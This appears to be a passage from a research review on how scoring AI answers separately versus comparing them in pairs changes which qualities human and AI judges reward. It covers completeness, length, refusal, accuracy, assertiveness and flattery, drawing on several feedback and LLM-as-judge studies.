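A factor of 0.2 is severe, but it has a precedent. In another experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people rated how much charitable projects needed money. When they saw the projects together, they rated the one farthest from its goal 1.22 points higher than the one closest to its goal. The gap was 0.25 points, about a fifth as large, when they saw the projects separately. Low evaluability may not fully explain this, because people said the farthest project's need was about as easy to judge either way, and only the closest project's need was easier to judge in the comparison.

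With the same numbers, a side-by-side comparison can reward padding instead of completeness. In this case, X is longer than Y but contains nothing more. The judge vaguely believes that longer answers are better, but can't say whether 300 words is a lot for this question. Seen alone, X gets little credit for its length and loses. Beside Y, it is visibly longer and wins 6.8 to 5.8.

A comparison raises the weight of qualities that are hard to judge in isolation, whether or not they matter. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines evaluability bias as weighting a quality by how easy it is to evaluate instead of by how relevant it seems on reflection. A comparison can correct this bias when the neglected quality is important, but it makes the judgement worse when the quality is trivial and was rightly ignored.

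### Predictions for seven qualities

The table applies the theory to seven qualities of an answer. "Loses share" means that a quality, like tone in the example, keeps roughly its old weight while others gain.

| Quality | How easy it is to judge alone | Expected effect of a comparison | Confidence in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Hard, because omissions are invisible | Gains weight | Firm |
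| Length | Hard, except at the extremes | Gains weight | Firm on the size of the effect, less so on its direction |
| Refusal | Easy, because it is nearly yes or no | Loses share | Firm, unless the comparison shows that the refusal was unnecessary |
| Harm | Easy if blatant, hard if subtle | Blatant harm loses share | Fairly firm for blatant harm, open for subtle harm |
| Factual accuracy | Hard without checking | Gains weight if the judge can check | Could go either way |
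| Confidence | Easy to sense | Loses share, unless the judge uses it to settle a contradiction | Could go either way |
| Flattery | Easy to enjoy, harder to recognise as flattery | Loses share or starts to count against the answer, unless the judge likes it | Could go either way |

Completeness is the clearest case, because readers who don't know the subject can't easily tell what an answer leaves out until they see another answer that includes it. In the rice example, answer A omits the advice to cool the rice quickly, but few people would notice without seeing B. The effect should be weaker for judges with more expertise, since a food safety inspector would notice the omission straight away.

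Length should gain weight for the same reason, but it is less certain which answer judges will favour. Hsee and colleagues built their account for qualities where more is always better or always worse. Length has an ideal somewhere in the middle, so judges may favour the longer or the shorter answer, depending on which side of the ideal the two fall. Longer answers also tend to be more complete, so a judge who favours the longer one may be rewarding its extra content, its bulk or both.

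Refusal, by contrast, is often easy to judge alone, since a request either gets an answer or it doesn't. Hsee and colleagues point out that this is often true of qualities with only two possible values, because anyone who sees one value knows whether it is the better or the worse. But a judge who sees only a refusal may not be able to tell whether a safe and useful answer was possible. A second answer can show that it was.

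The results of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) fit the ranking of refusal and accuracy. The researchers collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, and a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

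Raters thus gave more weight to the error that was easier to spot. This doesn't prove that evaluability caused the difference, because a refusal leaves the user with nothing and so may deserve a heavy penalty. Raters saw two answers at once and scored each, but seeing both was not enough to make them give accuracy much weight. Accuracy might have counted for even less if they had seen one answer at a time, but no group did.

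When two answers contradict each other, comparing them could give accuracy more weight or less. If one answer says that cooked rice keeps for four days and the other says ten, a judge who sees only the second may accept it. A judge who sees both knows that at least one is wrong, and if that judge looks the matter up, accuracy will decide the comparison. A judge who can't or won't check will probably pick whichever answer sounds more confident, so the comparison would give confidence more weight. If both answers say ten days, the judge has no contradiction to notice, and seeing both adds nothing.

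Hosking and colleagues show how badly confidence can mislead a judge who doesn't check. They used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively, had crowdworkers look for factual errors, and carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

| Tone of the answers | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
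|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the least accurate, but crowdworkers thought they were the most accurate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers missed errors even though the instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may seem more assertive because they are good.

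AI judges can fail in a similar way. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) describes an AI judge that scored summaries of news articles without seeing the articles. On average, it gave 0.777 to summaries with invented conspiracy theories and 0.117 to summaries written by people. Seeing the articles helped only a little, changing the scores to 0.703 and 0.234. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges seem more accurate on questions they can answer correctly themselves. This supports the condition that a judge must be able to check the answer, although the questions a model answers correctly may also be easier to judge.

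The theory gives no single prediction for flattery. A compliment at the start of an answer is pleasant to read on its own. If it works like tone, it should carry less weight in a comparison. Next to a plain answer with the same content, it may also look like an attempt to please, and a judge who dislikes that will mark it down. But flattery can also mean agreeing with a mistaken user. If the judge shares the mistake, the flattering answer could become more attractive next to one that corrects it.

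Predictions about harm need the most caution. Blatant harm, such as an insult, is easy to recognise in a single answer, so it should carry less weight in a comparison, which makes other qualities more visible. A thorough answer with one objectionable passage might score lower than its rival when the two are rated separately but be preferred when they are shown side by side, as happened with the candidate for Congress who had a conviction. Subtle harm, such as a wrong dose in medical advice, should follow the same pattern as factual accuracy. The data from Hosking and colleagues can't test these predictions, because fewer than 1% of their texts were harmful and the estimated weight of harm was zero.

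### When a weighted sum is too simple

These predictions assume each quality has a weight that a comparison can raise or lower, but real judges may not work like that. A refusal can make tone and length irrelevant, and a judge may ignore small errors but reject any answer with a serious one.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) proved that for some patterns of preference, even the best weighted sum of criterion scores predicts overall scores about as badly as random guessing. It can also make the less important of two criteria look more important. Their own method assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and it departs from a weighted sum only as far as the data justify. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, it eliminated up to 69% of the error that a better model could remove, though that error was small compared with the random variation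 between raters.

Hosking and colleagues estimated their weights by fitting a weighted sum, so the exact sizes are less trustworthy than the broad finding that refusal counted for more than accuracy. For the same reason, experiments on whether a comparison changes these weights shouldn't rely only on fitting one weighted sum to each format. A safer test is to change one quality of an answer and keep the rest the same.

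Kitch and Shah also analysed reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers rated each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, then gave an overall score. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall score. Contribution is surely harder than presentation for someone outside the field to judge, so this result suggests that knowledge can lead an expert to give weight to a hard-to-judge quality, as a comparison does for a novice. But reviewers who like a paper may also raise their rating of its contribution afterwards. The crowdworkers did something similar when Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different prompt. They rated those answers as less factual, although changing the prompt doesn't make a statement false.

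Differences in weights can have large effects. Using a simplified model of the review process, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer kept their three ratings but combined them in the same way.

### Does an AI judge need the comparison as much as a person does?

A language model is trained on far more answers than any annotator has read, so it might already be able to recognize a complete or overlong answer. Under the theory, such knowledge would make the evaluation mode less important. The evidence so far is mixed, and most of it concerns judgements about money and policies.

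Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate from −50 to +50 how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They summarised the ratings with a curve:

strength of rating = β × amount^ρ

Here β sets the overall strength and ρ sets the sensitivity to size. If ρ is 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating, and if ρ is 0, the amount makes no difference. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts under three conditions. When each amount came in its own prompt, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20, so ten times the money raised the rating by about half. When all the amounts came in one prompt, ρ was 0.87 to 0.98, so ten times the money multiplied the rating by seven to ten.

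These models must have read a great deal about money, but they were still not sensitive to amounts seen alone. Rating everything in one list might encourage a model to spread its numbers out, but Marks and Vollberg also had the models rate one amount at a time with their earlier ratings in view. The average ρ was then 0.34 to 0.56, between the results for amounts seen alone and amounts rated in one list. This matters for AI judges because developers often score each answer in a fresh prompt, where a model can't gradually learn the range as a human annotator does.

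Newer models may need less help. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a cleaner-water policy, showing them one policy and one tax at a time. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended yes every time, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. At that price, GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87% of the time, while the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did so 0% and 8% of the time. The two newest models also passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score of whether a larger benefit was worth at least as much as a smaller one it contained. People failed this kind of test with the migrating birds.

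A model can be sensitive to a quality and still weigh it incorrectly. The two newest models' valuations were about four and six times the human average in the original survey. As Alexander and Kling point out, a model could also pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income. Still, both models distinguished good offers from bad ones without a side-by-side comparison, which low evaluability is supposed to prevent.

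AI judges seem less sensitive to differences between answers than they are, partly because they score in whole numbers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score single answers to 5,000 prompts. Scores bunched near the top, and some judges gave even the worse answer in a pair an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the better answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in another 42.5%. When the researchers instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, as Lee and colleagues had done for RLAIF, accuracy on pairs typically held steady or improved, by up to 5 points on average.

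The reversal in the worked example requires the effect of one quality on the score to shrink more than the effect of the other. If a judge squeezes all scores towards 8, the effects of completeness and tone shrink together, and the better answer stays ahead or ties. Bunched scores alone therefore don't show that an AI judge is neglecting completeness.

Developers can also train a judge on comparisons before it starts scoring. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training small AI judges on single answers together with pairs built from those answers, then testing them on single answers only. Adding the pairs raised their F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 2.5 points. Those pairs targeted a stated criterion. If a developer instead used ordinary preference pairs in which the longer answer usually won, the judge could learn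 to favor length, even when scoring single answers.

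## Do human raters of AI answers contradict themselves across formats?

When one group of people scores AI answers one at a time and another group compares the same answers in pairs, the two groups often disagree about which answer is better. In the best-known measurement, Bansal and colleagues found disagreement about 60% of the time. Among human raters, roughly three-quarters of that disagreement comes from pairs where one format produced a winner and the other a tie, and ordinary inconsistency between judges could explain much of the rest.

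The researchers took about 5,200 instructions from public collections and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, write five short answers to each. They drew 500 pairs of answers at random for people to judge. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen other workers saw the pairs and picked the better answer or called the two equal, an option they were asked to use sparingly. Both groups received the same guidelines, which listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and allowed personal judgement.

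Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three. They took the majority vote for choices. For scores, they averaged the three, rounded to a whole number and treated the answer with the higher result as the winner. They also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judge 42,000 pairs in both formats. They later trained their reward models on GPT-3.5's labels, not the human ones.

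The first table shows how the human scores and choices lined up, as shares of the 500 pairs.

| Human scores | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| All pairs | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The second shows the same for GPT-3.5.

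| GPT-3.5 scores | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.7% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 57.4% |
| Answer 1 higher | 9.7% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 21.6% |
| Answer 2 higher | 9.7% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 21.0% |
| All pairs | 47.1% | 26.5% | 26.4% | |

The two formats agree in the diagonal cells, which add up to 40.6% for people and 42.0% for GPT-3.5. The disagreement is therefore 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.

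### Ties and reversals

A pair outside the diagonal is either a preference reversal, where the two formats produce opposite winners, or a case where one format produces a tie and the other a winner.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite winners, among pairs with a winner in both formats | 34% | 38% |

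A tie in one format hardly contradicts a winner in the other. In the rice example, both answers scored 6, and the judge still preferred B when they appeared together. The number of ties also depends on the method. About 80% of the scores were above 4, so ties were bound to be common, and rounding added more, since averages of 3.67 and 4.33 both become 4.

GPT-3.5's ties between answers shown together arose differently. The researchers told the model to pick one of the two answers and didn't offer a tie. They asked twice, with the order swapped, and recorded "equal" whenever the model changed its pick. So the 47.1% in the table is the share of pairs where swapping the order changed the model's choice, which is weak evidence that it found the answers equally good.

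The last row of the table is the better guide to contradiction. If scores and choices were unrelated, they would give opposite winners in about half of the pairs where both give a winner. The observed rates, 34% and 38%, are not far below that. Overall agreement is also close to chance, at 40.6% of pairs in the human table compared with the 33% expected from unrelated labels with the same totals.

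The human figures can't show whether any individual rater contradicted themselves, because nobody judged in both formats. GPT-3.5 did contradict itself, since the same model produced both sets of labels. In a smaller test with other models, the disagreement between formats was 54% for a later version of GPT-3.5 and 50% for GPT-4.

### How much would people disagree without a change of format?

Some of the human disagreement must come from comparing two different groups. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,400 people from 75 countries scored answers by 21 models. They found that people differed stably in how much weight they gave to concrete features of an answer, above all its length. Two groups of 13 might therefore weigh qualities differently even if both used the same format.

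Bansal and colleagues measured how well people agree within one format. They compared a fourth worker's choice with the majority of the other three, giving full credit for the same verdict and half credit if only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. The same rule can be applied to the human table above:

agreement across formats = 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%

Changing the format therefore reduced agreement no more than changing the person did, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. The first compares one person with a panel of three, and the second compares two panels. Panels are more consistent than individuals, so the second figure should have been higher if the format made no difference. The format may therefore have an effect, but these figures don't show how large it is.

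Two people using the same format produce a similar mix of ties and reversals. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas generated by AI systems. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. For the Alpaca answers, verdicts from the two formats matched 40.6% of the time and favored opposite winners 14.2% of the time.

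The most useful baseline would be how often people contradict themselves when asked the same question twice, but few studies of AI feedback measure this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so while studying whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information. Participants compared two answers to a question of their own, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated their preference 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

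With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. In some of the failures, the rater may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing the choice. But the researchers chose pairs whose answers differed substantially, which should have made the choices easier to repeat.

A rough calculation shows how much of the 34% such inconsistency could produce. Suppose that each pair has a better answer, that one judge picks it with probability p whatever the format, and that judges make mistakes independently. A majority of three then picks it with probability

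P = 3p² − 2p³

and two panels pick opposite winners with probability 2P(1 − P). A single judge repeats their own choice with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| p | Judge repeats own choice | Two panels of three pick opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 19% |

If the Mechanical Turk workers were as consistent as the participants who repeated 68% of their choices, noise would explain a little over half of the reversals. If they were only as consistent as people with a slight preference, noise would explain all of them. The second case may be closer to the truth, because all the Alpaca answers came from one small model and many were close in quality. The calculation isn't conclusive, because it leaves out ties and treats every difference in taste as a mistake. Still, noise could account for so many of the reversals that a 34% reversal rate is not by itself evidence that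 people value different things in the two formats.

Contradictions seem to be more common when the two answers have close scores. Among pairs with a clear winner on scores, Bansal and colleagues found an average gap of 1.58 points when the choice agreed with the scores and 1.28 points when it contradicted them. The workers who compared answers also agreed less with each other on the inconsistent pairs. Noise would produce this pattern, since a small error is enough to flip a close pair. An evaluability effect would also show up mostly in close pairs.

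*Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) also suggests that such choices are fragile. The study used five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, with the same two models supplying one summary each per pair. Raters favoured the same model across all five pairs only 46% of the time. They could have had good reasons to switch, since the summaries changed from pair to pair, but a single comparison poorly predicted which model they would favour next.

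Developers often deal with this by discarding unstable pairs. Wang and colleagues dropped tasks on which annotators differed widely or their preferences averaged about zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This filtering makes the data cleaner but also removes many of the close pairs in which a change of format could have changed the winner.

### Are scores any steadier than choices?

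In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who scored nearly identical items differently. PRISM contains 683 cases in which one person rated answers to two almost identical prompts on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of them. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the figure was 35.7%.

The PluriHarms figure includes some prompt pairs that deserved different ratings, because only three of the seven pairs had the same meaning in different words. For those three, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of the same request.

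The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave different scores to identical answers to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The sample includes only cases where the scores differed, so it shows how large the differences can be but not how often they occur.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of these cases to people having no real opinion, as with the greeting, or forming one on the spot. But the scores may also have depended on which other answers were shown. PRISM participants saw up to four answers to the same prompt and scored them all, so they were giving absolute feedback in joint evaluation. According to Chen and colleagues, the typical gap between the highest and lowest score within a conversation was 52 points. The greeting may have looked better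 next to three poor replies than next to three good ones. If so, the display caused part of the apparent inconsistency, and collecting repeated scores for answers shown alone would avoid this effect.

How consistently people score may also be related to how high their scores are. In PluriHarms, raters who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who averages everyone's scores could therefore end up with a more permissive standard than the most consistent raters would set. However, the high ratings could themselves explain the consistency, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

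People are more consistent in some judgments than in others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two AI answers were gave highly stable ratings when they saw the same pair again in reverse order. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people from the original PRISM study reread their own description of how an AI should behave about 22 months later, and 92% said that it still held. Agreeing with one's own words is easier than reproducing them, so this figure probably overstates their consistency.

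People's consistency varies more widely in tests outside AI feedback. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people retook several questionnaires after two weeks. They gave the same answer to 80% of items in a general social survey and 58% in a personality test, and repeated 53% of their choices in economic games. Repeating 68% of preferences between chatbot answers is therefore unremarkable.

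### Scoring the same answers side by side

The main experiment changed both the display and the response scale at once. In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues describe a further test that changed only the display. Annotators saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. The researchers turned these scores into winners and ties and compared them with the results from the original scores, which people had given to one answer at a time. The results differed on 58% of 500 comparisons.

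This is almost the same as the 59.4% in the main experiment, even though both sets now used the same scale. The researchers conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers instead of one. If that is right, how many answers people see matters more than whether they have to choose between them, as one would expect from the evaluability hypothesis.

But the test lacks a control group. To show that the display caused the disagreement, the researchers would have needed new people to score the answers separately again, to see how often the two sets of separate scores disagreed. Their other data suggest that they would have disagreed often. One worker's score differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on average, while the gap between two answers with different scores was only about 1.3 to 1.6 points. The differences between workers were therefore nearly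 as large as the differences between answers that the workers were supposed to detect.

Different people could also score the two answers in a pair. If a lenient worker scores A and a strict one scores B, A can get the higher score without being better. The appendix doesn't report who gave the side-by-side scores or how many of the disagreements were ties, so the 58% can't be broken down the way the main result can.

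Wang and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the response scale, and scores and choices agreed closely. Together, the two results suggest that the disagreement came from the display. However, Wang's annotators chose right after scoring, and someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 is unlikely to pick the second. They may have matched their choices to their scores partly to look consistent.

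### Which qualities gained weight?

Bansal and colleagues name qualities that they believe mattered. According to their abstract, people gave higher scores to denser answers but preferred accuracy when comparing. The worked example in the body of the paper contradicts this. In it, people who compared the answers reportedly chose one for its density, while people who scored that answer marked it down for being dense.

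The example comes from 50 instructions for which workers also explained their judgements. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and had "PersonX" as its answer. Both answers failed. The first asked who was better at peeling oranges, and the second told a longer story that gave away its answer. Two of the three people who compared them chose the second; one said it made more sense, and the other said the first was boring. Three people scored the first answer 4, 4 and 5. Three scored the second 2, 1 and 2, and their explanations mostly listed the rules it broke.

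None of the raters mentioned density, which is the researchers' own interpretation. A simpler reading is that people who saw one answer checked it against the instructions, while people who saw two rule-breaking answers couldn't separate them that way and judged them by which was more interesting. That would fit the prediction that qualities close to yes-or-no carry less weight in a comparison, but the evidence comes from a handful of people and one odd task.

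Another published example fits the prediction about completeness. Of two answers to a question about the video game series Age of Empires, one summarised a source text and the other copied most of it. All three people who compared them chose the longer copy, praising its detail. People who saw one answer at a time gave the summary an average of 5 and the copy an average of 4, and one complained that the copy "simply copies the input". In a third example, two of three people chose the answer with the lower average score, but the averages were 6 and 6.67, a gap too small to need an explanation.

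The paper prints six of these cases and doesn't count the reasons across all 50 instructions, so it doesn't establish whether either format favors density, accuracy or anything else. The larger dataset also offers little evidence of a preference for density. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, with 37.8 and 37.7 different words respectively. Average length showed no trend across scores, at 49.7 words for answers that scored 3 and 48.3 for answers that scored 7.

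These averages also don't support the prediction that length matters more when people compare answers, but they are a weak test of it. The answers were all short, and if some people preferred longer answers and others shorter ones, these preferences would cancel out in the average. In PRISM, where answers came from many models and people saw several at once, Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly linked to scores as measures of the qualities participants had been asked about.

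### The same people in both formats

Newer studies have had the same people use both formats, but to judge translations and paintings instead of general AI answers. The closest is *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025). Professional translators judged machine translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two was better. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways, and the researchers converted the marked errors into scores.

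This design separates the effect of the display from the effect of the task. The table shows how often two methods ranked a pair of translations the same way, averaged over the two languages.

| What changed | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only the display (errors marked alone or side by side) | 63.5% |
| Only the task (errors marked side by side, or a choice) | 62.8% |
| Both | 55.4% |

Changing the display reduced agreement about as much as changing the task, and changing both reduced it more. This is better evidence than the Alpaca experiment that format matters, because the same translators judged in each format. But they never repeated a method, so there is no baseline for how consistent they are when the method stays the same. Some of the 36 or 37 points by which they fell short of full agreement must be noise.

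The study also gives the clearest sign that a quality can gain weight in side-by-side comparison. In translations from Chinese, translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side than when they saw one at a time. Song and colleagues checked 50 passages from one system and found many accuracy errors that the same translators had missed in the single-translation format. The translators had also reclassified some errors from style or terminology to accuracy. This fits the prediction that accuracy gains weight when judges can check it, as translators who have the original text can. For English to German, however, the mix of errors hardly changed.

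The translators marked single translations in 2023 and marked pairs side by side in 2024. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, they marked the same words in both 27% of the time in the first round and 68% of the time when the two appeared together in the second. But the figure also rose to 47% for translations that never appeared together. Practice, or getting better at spotting errors after many comparisons, may therefore account for part of the improvement.

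Ties were less common when translators assessed one translation at a time (about 7% of pairs) than when they chose between two (16% to 19%), the opposite of the Alpaca study. Scores added up from many small errors match far less often than the whole-number ratings from 1 to 7 used in that study. The number of ties therefore depends heavily on how fine the scale is, which is another reason to be cautious about the 60% headline figure.

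In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert scored paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, rested for two days, and then compared paintings in pairs on the same qualities. The researchers wrongly state that the Alpaca experiment also used the same annotators for both formats.

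The experts agreed more when they chose between two items than when they scored them. After the researchers converted the scores into winners and ties, agreement was 0.31 for scores and 0.37 for choices, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All five experts gave the same verdict on 29% of pairs using scores and 42% using choices. Part of the reason is that they used the scoring scale differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 for the strictest to 3.65 for the most lenient. The gap was widest for overall quality and artistic conception, and narrowest for colour.

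These experts were also more consistent than the people who compared chatbot answers. Each expert gave the same verdict 78% to 93% of the time when shown a pair again in the same phase. They made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in at most 4.5% of possible cases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified people often made such circular choices when the AI answers were complex and of high quality. Expertise and judging a single named quality probably both make raters more consistent.

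Higher agreement between experts doesn't show whether each expert favoured the same paintings in both formats. Zhao and colleagues plan to release every individual score and choice, including the repeated judgements. Anyone could then count how often an expert's choices contradicted their own scores, and subtract how often the expert's repeated choices contradicted their earlier ones. Nobody has yet published that comparison for general AI answers.

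## Do AI judges reward different qualities when they compare than when they score?

Researchers can ask an AI judge to score two answers separately and then, in a fresh prompt, to compare them. Using the same judge for both tasks, with no memory carried over, avoids a weakness of most of the human studies, which used different people for each format. In these experiments, tone and wordiness sway AI judges more when they compare, and the judges are more likely to miss real differences when they score. Whole-number scores can hide a small preference that a comparison reveals, so part of the gap does not reflect a difference in what the judge values.

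### Adding a distraction

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied what they call distracted evaluation. This happens when a judge has a clear criterion to apply and an irrelevant feature changes its verdict anyway:

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

x is the prompt, y is an answer, p is the criterion and R is the judge's verdict. y_f is y with a distractor feature f added, and y and y_f must be equally good by criterion p.

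The researchers used three distractor features. Assertive versions of an answer sounded authoritative and certain, wordy versions used dense, academic language, and flattering versions were very polite and encouraging. The flattering versions did not have to agree with a user's mistakes, so the experiment covers only a mild form of flattery.

The judges were four open models from 2024, two small and two large. The researchers left out GPT models, partly because these models had written or edited many of the answers, and partly because the study required the probability of each verdict. The researchers ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and combined the results.

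The main test used MT-Bench, a public set of 80 questions, with answers by six models. Each judge first chose between two original answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add one distractor feature, under instructions to keep all facts and numbers unchanged, even wrong ones. If the judge then preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip. They repeated the test with judges scoring answers from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them.

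| Judge | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, each of the three features flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% to 10% of scores. The large judges were no steadier than the small ones.

The study had no control in which o3-mini rewrote an answer without adding a distractor. Because o3-mini probably writes better than several of the six models, which included Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B from 2023, some of the rewritten answers may have deserved to win. In those cases the comparison would have detected an improvement that the scores missed.

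The same weakness can distort public rankings of models. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

### Steady or insensitive?

The 9% figure is good news only if the scores also respond to real differences in quality, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip but would be useless.

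A second set of answers illustrates this worry. The researchers wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that software can check, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs". Every answer followed all three instructions and the judges assessed only the formatting, so an original and its rewritten version should have tied. Judges gave the two versions the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but when comparing them, called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time.

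The tied scores were correct in this case, but a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would also have produced them. Rounding could produce them too. If an assertive tone raises a judge's opinion of an answer from 5.9 to 6.1, both round to 6 and the scores tie, but a judge who has to choose will pick the assertive version. The tone has the same small weight in both formats, and only the response scale differs. The researchers describe their scores as probability-weighted averages, which would almost never be exactly equal, so they probably counted ties on whole-number scores.

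They responded to the objection with an experiment using answers of different quality. For each prompt, they produced one answer that followed all the instructions and three that broke one, two or all three of them. They then made the worse answers more assertive and left the good one alone. Before this change, the judges could identify the better answer in both formats, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. Once the worse answers sounded more assertive, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B made many more mistakes when comparing, mainly when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. Their scores stayed about as accurate as before.

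This rules out the most damaging version of the objection, since the scores did separate good answers from bad ones. It is also better evidence of a change in attribute weight than the flips are, because rounding can't explain why a judge would prefer an answer it scores lower. But the experiment used only one distractor feature, and a judge can find the flaws it tested by checking a single answer against a checklist, so it doesn't show that scores pick up subtler flaws.

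Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested such flaws in *PersEvalBench*. They built 403 long conversations in which a user reveals preferences, and for each they wrote two replies to the final request. One reply used the preferences properly and the other made a single mistake, such as following a requirement for online-only meetings that the user had since dropped. They matched the replies for style, completeness and level of detail, so that neither had a distractor feature that could sway a judge. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than those in the distractor experiment.

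When judges scored the replies separately, they rated the correct one higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When they compared the replies, they picked the correct one in 89.0%. Judges therefore missed more than a third of the errors when scoring, but they rated the wrong reply higher in only about 1% of pairs, so when the scores differed, they were right about 98% of the time. A developer who discards ties would get fewer labels from scores than from comparisons, but a larger share of them would be correct.

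It is possible to catch these errors when seeing only one reply at a time. Human annotators, who also saw replies individually, recognised 94.4% of the cases where a reply failed to use a relevant preference. The best AI judge with a reported result on the same cases recognised 63.9%.

The wording of the scoring prompt can also affect the number of ties. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the prompt for scoring conversations from 0 to 10 had to discourage middle scores because ratings otherwise clustered between 5 and 7.

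### Which format picks the better answer?

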